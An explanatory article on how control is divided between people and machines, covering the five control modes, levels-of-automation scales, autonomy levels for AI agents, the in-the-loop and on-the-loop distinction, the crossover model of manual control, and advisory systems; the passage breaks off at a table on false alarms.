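# Control modes in human-automation interaction and why control matters for accountability

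## What control means and the five modes

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people and machines do tasks together, such as flying aircraft, running power stations and driving cars. One of its oldest questions is how to divide the work. A driver may steer alone, steer with warnings from a machine, watch a machine steer, share the steering with it, or sit in the back and let it drive. Each of these five arrangements is a control mode, a way of dividing control of a task between a person and a machine.

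The division of control between people and machines matters most when something goes wrong, because somebody then has to answer for it, and the person nearest to the machine may have had very little say in what it did. Safety specialists have treated control and accountability together for some time. In 2011 Gudela Grote of ETH Zürich and Johannes Weyer of TU Dortmund organised a workshop on the two subjects for academics and practitioners from several fields. Marsden (2011) summarised the discussion for decision-makers in *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems*.

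### The control loop

Control is stronger than influence. A passenger who shouts at the driver influences the car, but the driver controls it. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) say that an agent controls a situation when it has enough influence to bring the situation into the region it prefers, or to keep it there. Control therefore presupposes a goal, and different people may have different goals. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on the study of company boards to define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and to conclude that it requires observation as well as direct action. Control, then, is the power to set a goal, observe whether it is being met, and change the outcome in time.

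Engineers describe control as a loop. A driver trying to stay in her lane sees the painted line (sensing), realises that the car is drifting towards it (analysis), chooses to steer left rather than brake (decision) and turns the wheel (action). She then sees the gap to the line widen and bases her next correction on that (feedback). The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, considered this kind of feedback the basic mechanism of control in both animals and machines. If the driver shuts her eyes and turns the wheel by a remembered amount, she is still acting, but her loop is open and she cannot correct a mistake.

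John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, divided the loop differently, into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Manheim and Homewood complain that people who use his scheme to grade machines tend to neglect the orienting stage, where Boyd had put almost all of the complexity. This neglect matters in practice because a person can be ready to press the right button without understanding what is going on.

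The words "in time" in the definition carry a good deal of weight. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems*, draw a single loop that a person and a machine share, and mark on it the points at which the operator can perceive, decide and act. Those points have to fall early enough to affect events already in motion. As a rough inequality:

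time to perceive + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time left before the outcome is settled

Suppose the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second and the line is half a metre away, so the driver has one second. If she needs 0.4 seconds to notice, 0.3 to choose and 0.2 to turn the wheel, and the car needs another 0.2 to respond, the total is 1.1 seconds and the car crosses the line. Her hands were on the wheel throughout, but she had no control over whether the car crossed the line. She may still have had control over whether it reached the ditch. Asking whether somebody "had control" therefore makes little sense without specifying the outcome and the time.

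### Ability, authority, responsibility and liability

In ordinary speech, people confuse control with several other things. Flemisch and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who causes an accident, and a slightly fuller version of their example shows the differences. In this version, a man drinks at a party, drives home in his own car with a sober friend beside him, and hits a cyclist who is riding without lights.

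Ability is having the skill, information and resources to run the loop. The driver has lost this ability, but his friend, who holds a licence, still has it. Authority is the recognised right to decide or act, which may differ from the ability to do so. The friend has no authority over somebody else's car. The driver, as its owner, would normally have authority, but he lost the legal right to drive when he passed the alcohol limit, so nobody in the car has both ability and authority during this journey.

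Causal responsibility is how much an agent's own contribution determined the outcome. Here, most of it lies with the man's driving, and some perhaps with the missing lights. Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of praise or blame. At the moment of the crash, the man could not see the road properly or do much about it. Flemisch and colleagues argue that we can still blame him because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink knowing that he would have to drive.

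Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, in this case the police and a court. Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm. It can fall on a party nobody blames. For example, the man's insurer may owe the cyclist money even though it did nothing to cause the harm.

People who work with machines can easily be given responsibility for things they cannot control. The Delft researcher David Abbink, in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, notes that makers of driver-assisted cars such as Tesla hold the driver responsible at all times, although in many accidents with such cars people cannot realistically step in soon enough. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system he could not really control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Assigning the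 driver a duty in a manual does not give him the ability to carry it out, and whether he can fairly be held accountable for the result without that ability is a separate question.

### The five modes

The main ways of dividing control differ in who acts on the task, who can start or stop an action, and whether a person can still change the outcome in time. The five modes in the table are a working classification that compares familiar engineering terms on these three points.

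| Mode | Who acts | Who can start or stop an action | Can a person change the outcome in time? | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person; the machine at most passes the action on | The person | Yes, by acting | An unaided driver |
| Advisory | The person, with warnings or recommendations from the machine | The person | Yes, by following the advice or going against it | A lane-departure warning |
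| Supervisory | The machine, towards goals that the person sets | The person; the machine only within its instructions | Yes, by intervening, given attention and enough time | Partial automation that the driver must watch |
| Interactive | Both, at once or by turns | Either | Yes, with the machine or against it | A steering wheel through which both apply force |
| Automatic | The machine | The machine | No; people act only beforehand or afterwards | A driverless taxi |

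Keeping a car in its lane can illustrate all five modes. In manual control, the driver watches the road, decides how to steer and turns the steering wheel, and the steering column carries her movement to the car's wheels. A lane-departure warning system adds a camera that tracks the painted lines. The system does some of the sensing and analysis, and shakes the seat or sounds a tone when the car drifts. If she ignores the warning, the car leaves the lane as it would have without the system.

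Partial automation takes over the action as well. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and physical machinery, describes the car as controlling steering and acceleration together while the driver supervises it continuously. Tesla's "Autopilot" belongs here because, as Flemisch and colleagues describe it, the system needs the driver's full attention for the whole journey, although its name may suggest otherwise. There are now two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the machine makes small steering corrections many times a second. In the outer loop, the driver watches whether those corrections are producing a safe journey. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) defines supervisory control by this structure. One or more people set a computer's starting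 conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and motors. The term comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed work and report back in summary.

In the interactive mode, a motor and the driver turn the steering wheel at the same time. If the driver pushes left with a torque of three newton-metres and the motor pushes right with one, the net torque on the wheel is two newton-metres to the left. The driver feels the motor's resistance and can yield to it or override it, while the machine measures her push and can adapt to it. Either can start a correction without being prompted by the other. Engineers call this shared control when both act at once, as here, and traded control when they take turns.

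The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses a destination and may be able to ask the car to pull over, but neither helps two seconds before a collision. No person is in the loop for the lane-keeping task, and people affect it only by designing and testing the car beforehand or by investigating and repairing it afterwards.

Some writers would object that designing the car is itself control. Manheim and Homewood count limits fixed in advance as control. Their example is a fuel-injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to oversee and depends on strict limits that its designers built in. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policies on weapons and vehicles and finds two kinds of human control in them. Direct control includes an operator's power to override the machine, while indirect control concerns how far people can trust the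 system's performance.

The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. An engineer who reads crash reports and changes the software runs a loop with a goal, feedback and a means of acting, but each cycle takes months and covers a whole fleet. She has some control over how the taxis will drive next year, but none over what a particular taxi does at a junction now. The five modes describe control of a task while it is running, so her work falls outside the loop they describe. Flemisch and colleagues also point out that as the time between an advance instruction and the event grows, and the situation becomes more complex, the result becomes so hard to foresee that most people would no longer call it control.

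A system's official description does not settle its mode either. If the driver of a partly automated car falls asleep, or looks up half a second before impact, the answer to the third question is no, and the car is under automatic control for that stretch of road. Even a real power to stop the machine may mean little in practice. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is only "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement over the use of force. Such an operator still passes all three tests for supervisory control, because the tests cover only who could have changed the outcome, not whether that person thought about it.

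### Other names, and several modes in one system

Neighbouring fields use the same terms differently. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter on operating robots from a distance, puts manual control at one end of the spectrum and supervisory control at the other, with no category for a robot that nobody commands. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, uses supervisory control as the umbrella term and expects students to classify supervisory schemes as manual, traded, shared or autonomous. Sheridan and Hennessy have a broad definition alongside their strict one. The broad definition includes computers that only combine data into a clearer display, which would count as advisory in the table. They also use "control modes" to mean the states of an industrial process: starting and stopping, normal operation, managing faults, and standing idle for maintenance.

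Public transport has its own grades of automation. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) lists the lowest three as manual operation without automatic protection, manual operation with automatic protection, and semi-automatic operation. By the three questions, the second of these mixes human and automatic control, because the driver runs the train by hand but the protection system can brake it without her.

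"Shared control" is perhaps the loosest of these terms. *Automation*, a chapter in Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta's (2025) textbook on human-computer interaction, applies it to power steering, where the machine amplifies the driver's effort; to an automatic gearbox, which relieves the driver of a chore; and to assisted parking, where the machine steers and the driver keeps some control of the brake. In the table, power steering counts as manual control because the motor never starts or stops anything on its own. This narrower usage groups together the cases in which a machine can do something the person did not ask for, because those cases make it difficult to work out who did what.

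Most real systems also use several modes at once, one for each function. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions in a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger autonomously, and some also navigate autonomously, but they do not target autonomously. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, uses motion detectors to find targets autonomously but does not trigger autonomously. Nuclear power stations, as Sheridan and Hennessy described them in 1984, divide the work by the severity of the fault. Electronics start the emergency systems in extreme conditions, for instance by injecting coolant at high pressure, while the operators must follow up and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

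Driving can be divided by level as well as by function. Hornbæk and colleagues distinguish choosing a destination, choosing a manoeuvre such as merging into a lane, keeping a set distance from the car in front, and turning the wheel. A person can choose the destination and hand over the rest, as a taxi passenger does. Lundberg and Johansson describe more complicated cases, control rooms where designers have added one automated system after another. These systems communicate with each other poorly or not at all, and the operator may be acting on the same process as one of them. Calling such a control room "supervisory" is shorthand at best, and it is more useful to ask which mode each function was in at the moment that matters.

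### Why interactive control is not a step up from supervisory control

Measured by the machine's share of the action, interactive control can be less automated than supervisory control, although the table seems to show the machine doing more in each successive mode. Under supervisory control, a partly automated car may do all of the steering on a clear motorway for an hour while the driver touches nothing. Under interactive control, a force-sharing wheel may leave nearly all of the steering to the driver and add a nudge now and then.

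The order reverses if we rank the modes by how much initiative the machine has. Under supervisory control, the driver sets the machine's goals and decides when it starts and stops. Under interactive control, the motor in the shared wheel can begin a correction that nobody ordered and can push back while she resists. The interactive machine therefore has more freedom, even if it supplies a tenth of the force.

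The amount can also change from moment to moment without any change of mode. Researchers on shared control often compare it to riding a horse. As Hornbæk and colleagues explain, a rider on a familiar path keeps a loose rein, gives the horse the general direction and lets it place its own feet. When the horse does something she does not want, she tightens the rein and guides it closely. Horse and rider share the task throughout, and each has to understand what the other is trying to do, but how much of the work the horse does depends on the stretch of path. A single scale from human to machine, such as the ten-level one that engineers often cite, can measure only one of these quantities, and where interactive control falls on the scale depends on which one it measures.

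## Scales of automation and their critics

The ten-level scale came out of work on underwater robots. In the 1970s divers were close to the depth limit for safe work, and nobody could build a robot to do varied seabed jobs by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator at the surface might direct a vehicle equipped with sensors and mechanical arms, and how much of the work a computer could take on. It ordered the possibilities from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the levels the wording that engineers now usually quote. The first two columns of the table below follow that version, as reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), and the third adds the nearest of the five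 control modes.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest control mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Supervisory |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervisory, if the time is long enough |
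| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Usually automatic |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Automatic |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Automatic |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Automatic |

Suppose the vehicle's computer detects that a cable is about to snag. At level 4 it recommends backing away and leaves the operator to do it. At level 5 it backs away once she presses a button. At level 6 it backs away after ten seconds unless she presses a button to stop it, and at level 7 it backs away and then tells her.

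If the operator has fallen asleep, a level 5 vehicle stays where it is because it needs approval, while a level 6 vehicle moves because nobody has vetoed it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale treats the change as one more step. Without approval the process produces nothing, whereas a veto can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The five modes do not distinguish the two arrangements either, since both count as supervisory.

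Time causes another mismatch, since a vehicle is in practice under automatic control if its operator has only half a second to veto a move. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the operator afterwards. That difference matters a good deal to an investigator, but it does not affect whether the operator could have prevented the move. The operator may still control something larger than the single move. If a ship's computer changes course and then informs the captain, he cannot prevent the turn, but he may have an hour in which to turn back.

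Interactive control has no level of its own, because each level describes only how far the computer takes a single decision. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank already distinguished between sharing a task with a computer and trading it, but a one-dimensional scale like this had no place for sharing.

### Splitting automation into four functions

A lane-departure warning is also hard to place, because most of what it does comes before any decision. Aviation researchers met this problem early. Gawron recounts that in 1987 Earl Wiener used two scales, one for how much of the monitoring the computer does and one for how much of the controlling it does. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, and the ten levels in the table apply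 to selecting a decision or action.

Suppose, for example, that a car is 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 15 metres per second, so that they will collide in two seconds. In a collision-warning system, radar measures the gap and the closing speed, a computer divides the gap by the speed, and an alarm sounds. The driver then has to brake or swerve. Automatic emergency braking can use the same radar and calculation, but it also applies the brakes. Simple cruise control has a very different profile, since it holds a set speed without sensing the road ahead.

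| Function | Collision warning | Emergency braking | Simple cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High | Low: the car's own speed only |
| Analysing it | High | High | Low: compares that speed with the set speed |
| Selecting an action | Low: the alarm suggests braking | High | Low: the driver chooses the speed |
| Carrying it out | None | High | High: the machine works the throttle |

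On a single scale, the warning system and the cruise control might both fall near the middle, although they fail in opposite ways. The driver with the warning system may come to rely on the alarm and not look up when it stays silent. The driver with cruise control can see the lorry, but the car will hold its speed and hit it unless she acts. The profile also shows where a person could have changed the outcome. If the radar misses the lorry, both the warning and the emergency braking fail at the first function. If the radar works and the car with the warning system still hits the lorry, the next question is what the driver did in those two seconds.

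Other researchers kept a single scale but gave it fewer levels. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris used five: no automation, decision support, a machine that acts with the person's consent, a machine that the person can veto, and full automation. Gawron also mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. The last two differ mainly in how long the crew leaves the machine in control, which the ten-level scale does not measure.

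### Levels for cars

The best-known scale today is the one for cars. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) reports that Germany's federal highway research institute defined the levels in 2012 and that SAE International, an engineering standards body, later adapted them.

At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car takes over either the steering or the speed, and at level 2 it takes over both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car does not need the driver to take over as long as it stays within a defined area and suitable weather. A level 5 car can drive wherever a human driver could.

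The task of watching the road passes from the driver to the car between levels 2 and 3. In terms of the five modes, level 2 is supervisory, level 3 is traded control, and levels 4 and 5 are automatic. SAE grades only sustained automation, so a car that briefly brakes by itself in an emergency can still be at level 0.

A car's automation level does not show who is driving at a given moment. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish the level, which depends on what the machine can technically do, from the operating modes its user encounters. A car capable of level 3 may also let its owner drive by hand, with assistance, or with partial automation, and each extra mode adds transitions into and out of it. Drivers can keep track of only a limited number of modes. The road goes unmonitored if a driver believes the car is monitoring it after the car has handed that task back to her.

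### User roles for AI agents

AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, now have their own scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names its five levels after the user's role and applies the same request to each, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, while keeping the model, tools and computer the same.

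As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries and bits of code, and acts only when the user asks or approves. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and divides the work with it. She might give it the reading and do the data analysis herself. If the agent starts inventing references, she can take over its part.

A consultant has less power. The agent leads the work and asks her which areas to explore. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to take over or edit its output directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or her permission for a consequential step. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the agent may ask a consultant what she wants from the final report, but with an approver, it picks the format itself and asks her to confirm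 it. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The operator's role is close to advisory control, and the collaborator's is interactive control. Consultants and approvers exercise supervisory control. The observer's agent is under automatic control unless she can use the off-switch before harm happens. Interactive control therefore comes below supervisory control on this scale.

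Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

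Autonomy is not completely separate from capability, because no design choice lets a weak agent do difficult work unaided. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and the test they propose measures capability as well as design. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. If the developer swapped in a better model and changed nothing else, the agent would need less help and might move up a level.

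### In the loop, on the loop

Policymakers tend to ask for a "human in the loop" rather than a numbered level of automation, and people use that phrase for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux give two examples. One is a worker who labels training data on request, and the learning system cannot proceed without those labels. The other is a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, though the hiring system can operate without the manager's involvement.

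"On the loop" also has no settled meaning. Flemisch and colleagues use it for a person who supervises a running system and can intervene. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) uses it for people who analyse and improve an AI's strategies offline, during training. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really AI-in-the-loop, because the human is in control and the AI only supports them.

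Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for most decision systems. They trace it to control diagrams like one Sheridan and his colleagues drew in 1978, where information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to motors. A system that recommends decisions usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means informing her, usually without expecting her to act. An organisation can exploit this ambiguity by advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on the decisions. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

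Baum and Laux keep the terms and define them by cause. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it can but she can correct the decision. Which term applies depends on the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so she is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which they count as being on the loop in advance.

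Baum and Laux also count periodic review afterwards as being on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their scheme to tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. These tutors are on the loop, but they read each answer after the student has received it. Under the five modes, the system was under automatic control when it gave those answers.

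### Singh and Szajnfarber's taxonomy

In *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) try to organize the whole vocabulary by classifying what they call architectures, the ways people and AI divide tasks and relate to each other. They first ask whether the system strictly needs action from the human, the AI or both. If only one party is essential, they ask who decides when the other steps in. In oversight the overseer decides, and in delegation the party doing the main work decides. The examples here, driving and a simulated vehicle crossing a minefield, both appear in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025).

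| Arrangement | Who decides when the second party steps in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversees a person | The AI | Emergency braking, or a lane-departure warning |
| Person delegates to AI | The person | Adaptive cruise control |
| Person oversees AI | The person | A driver monitoring an autonomous driving mode |
| AI delegates to a person | The AI | The AI asks a person to choose between roads with similar travel times |
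| Both must act | Neither, since the system needs both | The AI proposes a route and waits for approval |

Architectures also differ in whether the second party can act on the system directly. Emergency braking is direct, while a lane-departure warning works only through the driver. In the minefield, a person who vetoes a particular road acts directly, while one who tells the AI to be more cautious in general acts indirectly. Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* uses these distinctions to expand two broad concepts into eleven architectures.

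They find that earlier frameworks concentrate on AI as a decision aid and on people supervising AI, and give much less attention to cases in which the AI oversees the person or hands work to her. Research has the same bias. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, notes that most evaluations of people and AI together test different ways of presenting advice, and that those comparing distinct arrangements typically compare only "in the loop" with "on the loop". The omission matters for accountability because the AI takes the initiative in the neglected cases. When an AI decides whether to call for help, a person can be ready and competent and still never hear about the decision that went wrong.

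The taxonomy also has unclear boundaries. The thesis classifies a plan that needs human approval as direct oversight, whereas the minefield presentation groups it with teamwork because both parties must act. Approval probably fits either category.

### Must more automation mean less control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, because a designer can then have more of one only by giving up some of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) admits that he repeated this view in his own writing. He now draws two axes, one for human control and one for automation, so that a design can be high on both.

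Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on human control, because they must act before anyone could intervene. Playing the piano is high on human control and low on automation. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both, at least in complex and poorly understood tasks. He mentions surgical robots, which automate more while giving surgeons finer control than they would have by hand. Surgeons can use them to make more precise cuts in organs that are difficult to reach.

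He also warns that both too much automation and too much human control can be dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe the software, and pilots were not trained to override it. To limit human control where it would be dangerous, an interlock on jet engines stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

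The surgical robot shows that automation and control can rise together, but in different parts of the task. The surgeon decides where to cut and the machine refines the movement. The trade-off remains for any single action at a given moment. If the driver is pressing the accelerator and the car is braking, the designer has to settle which prevails. Shneiderman concedes this for fast events such as airbag deployment. His objection is strongest against people who assign a single level to a whole system, and much weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues, who assign a level to each function.

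### How the parties depend on each other

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teams of people and robots, criticize levels of automation for a different reason. People and machines depend on each other while they work, but levels describe who does what as though each could do its share separately. Johnson and Bradshaw want designers to ask whether each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it if necessary.

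Two cars at level 2 might differ in all three respects. One might show the driver which vehicles it has detected and signal before it changes course, while the other changes course without doing either. Both cars divide the work with the driver in the same way, but only the first car's driver has much chance of catching a mistake early. According to a related rule that Shneiderman quotes from the roboticist Robin Murphy, robots in the field always fall short of the autonomy their builders intended, and this exposes a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem.

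Dependence can also affect a person's judgement. Baum and Laux compare a radiologist, who examines a scan herself and also sees what the AI has flagged, with a surgeon who sees a patient's internal structures through a digital overlay. Both may have the final say. But the radiologist can form a view independently, whereas the surgeon's view comes partly from the machine, so the surgeon is less able to check it.

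Shneiderman also dislikes ranking automation on a single scale, but he disagrees with Johnson's remedy. He rejects describing computers as teammates, partly because he wants to keep human responsibility clear. Johnson's practical advice still applies without the word "teammate", since a driver needs to predict what her car will do whether or not she thinks of it as one.

### Levels as a design aid

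Defenders of the levels reply that critics expect too much of them. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, which doesn't require automating as much as possible. Flemisch and colleagues still find levels very valuable in engineering, as long as designers use other concepts to explain the system to its users. A team designing the underwater vehicle has to choose between approval and veto at some point, and the scale at least makes that choice explicit.

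Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Such a model could still serve as a checklist, but Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels mainly by their effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. A designer who picks level 5 over level 6 to keep an operator alert is using the scale to predict behaviour, and if the prediction is wrong, the designer's reason for the choice is unsound.

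## Manual and advisory control

Under both manual and advisory control, nothing happens unless a person acts, so that person is the obvious one to question. Accountability can still be hard to determine, because someone can do all the steering herself but lose control when her corrections come too late, and someone who acts on advice may have had very little left to decide.

### Manual control and the crossover model

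In 1901 Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that the remaining problem was balancing and steering. Engineers later wanted to calculate in advance whether a pilot could handle a new aircraft, so they needed a mathematical description of the pilot as well as the aircraft. Some thought this almost impossible. W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing before the Second World War, pointed out that a pilot who found a good way of flying one machine would change his methods for the next.

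The engineer Duane McRuer made this adaptability the basis of his crossover model. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests in which a professional instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only an error, the gap between a randomly moving target and the output of a simulated machine. The pilot moved a stiff stick to keep the gap small. The pilot's response to the error changed when the machine's response to the stick changed between tests.

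| What a steady push on the stick does | Real example | How the operator responds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the output's position | A car's speed | To the error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| Sets its rate of change | A car's heading at low or moderate speed | In proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| Sets its acceleration | The attitude of a spacecraft without damping | To how fast the error is changing | 0.43 s |
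| Sets its rate of change, but the output also runs away by itself | An aircraft slowly entering a spiral | In proportion to the error | 0.07 s |

(The first row comes from a different and less practised person.) The operator's behaviour differs from row to row, but it makes up for the machine's peculiarities, so that the two together behave in much the same way each time. Near a frequency w, their combined response is roughly

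person × machine ≈ w · exp(−ts) / s

In this notation, dividing by s means adding up over time, and exp(−ts) means a delay of t seconds, so the output moves towards the target at a speed equal to w times the error t seconds ago. If w is 4 and a car was pointing 1 degree off course t seconds ago, it is now turning back at 4 degrees per second. The crossover frequency w, in radians per second, measures how strongly the person corrects. The loop nearly cancels disturbances much slower than w, but it can do little about much faster ones. The delay t includes thinking time, and *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) also counts the lag of nerves and muscles and delays in transmission.

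Now suppose the car's heading swings from side to side at the crossover frequency, with w = 4, so that a full swing takes about 1.6 seconds. Adding up over time puts the correction a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the error, and the delay puts it further behind. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, the correction arrives in time to reinforce the next swing instead of damping it. The phase margin is the lag still to spare before that point:

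phase margin = 90° − (w × t × 57.3°)

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the margin is about 33 degrees, so the car wobbles but settles. At 0.4 seconds, the margin is about −2 degrees, so the loop is unstable and each swing is slightly larger than the last. The driver has her hands on the wheel and corrects every error she sees, but her corrections now keep the car swinging.

Ordinary steering is usually safer than this. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical human delay. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) simulates an operator with w = 4.3 and a delay of 0.14 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 56 degrees. But a delay of 0.4 seconds is also plausible. In the spacecraft-like task, the instructor pilot's delay was slightly longer than 0.4 seconds, and the recordings show a nearly regular swing that was not in the target's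 motion.

A driver with a long delay can usually keep control by correcting more gently. If she halves w to 2, a delay of 0.4 seconds leaves a margin of 44 degrees. Her typical error doubles, however, because by McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb it is inversely proportional to w. Correcting more gently may not work with a machine whose error grows by itself. If the error grows at a rate of 2 per second when nobody corrects it, w has to be more than 2 to bring it back at all, and once the delay reaches half a second, no value of w works for someone who responds in proportion to the error.

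The machine may also add to the delay. Suppose a woman is driving a vehicle remotely, with a delay of 0.2 seconds in her own responses and another 0.2 in the video link. At w = 4 the vehicle will swing out of control, and a record of her steering will show her making it worse, although she responded as quickly as most people would. Whoever chose the link had more influence on the outcome than the record suggests. McRuer and Krendel add that adapting to an awkward machine takes effort and leaves the pilot less capacity to handle the unexpected. A skilled operator can therefore hide a bad design for years, and when she finally fails, she will appear to be at fault.

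The model covers only part of manual control. It describes a practised, attentive person correcting small errors that she cannot predict, and even then some of what she does is random. MathWorks, which offers the model as a simulation component, warns that it holds only near the crossover frequency and not for a sudden step in the input. The model does not cover a driver who swerves around a child, or one who sees a bend coming and starts to turn before there is any error.

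A person who acts at least knows what she has just commanded. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a supervisor normally has to infer the command from what the machine does. They asked ten people to judge which of three moving targets another person was following with a joystick. Participants were right 88% of the time with a hand resting on a second joystick that moved with the first, and 85% when they could only see it move. The difference is small, but it suggests that an operator gets some of her information by touch.

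### Warnings, recommendations and ranked options

A machine can advise a person with a warning, a recommendation, or a ranked list of options. A warning reports a condition and leaves the response open, as when a driver's phone alerts her to an accident ahead. A recommendation names one action, such as taking the next exit. A ranked list offers several actions in order, such as three routes sorted by travel time. A warning may be missing or false, and a recommendation may name the wrong action. A ranked list may leave out the best option or place it so low that nobody considers it, but it at least reminds the driver that she has a choice.

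Some of the first computers in chemical plants gave even milder advice than a warning. In the 1950s, operators set the temperatures, pressures and flows, and instruments held them at those values. The operators could not see the yield or efficiency while the process ran, because somebody had to calculate those from the readings. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) describes computers that supplied these figures, called operating guides, soon enough for operators to use them in resetting the controls.

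In the first trial, early in 1956, engineers from DuPont and Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a general-purpose computer in Philadelphia. The computer took in about ten measurements and calculated yields, production rates and losses. As far as Freilich knew, no digital computer had worked with a chemical process in real time before. That August, engineers sent readings from a new boiler near Pittsburgh to a computer in New York by teletype and received the results within an hour.

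Freilich saw a practical advantage in keeping the operator in the loop, since the plant would be no worse off than before if the computer failed. The operator could also handle unusual situations that nobody had programmed. But for some plants, advisory control was partly a trial period for the computer, since Freilich expected them to connect it directly to the controls once their engineers had enough data and confidence. A Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was already using a computer this way in 1959, and the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits it with higher efficiency and lower catalyst costs.

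### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can sound when there is a fault (a hit) or when there is none (a false alarm), and it can stay silent when there is a fault (a miss) or when all is well. Suppose that a fault is present in 1% of checks, and that the alarm detects 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 checks, this gives:

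| | Fault | No fault | Total |
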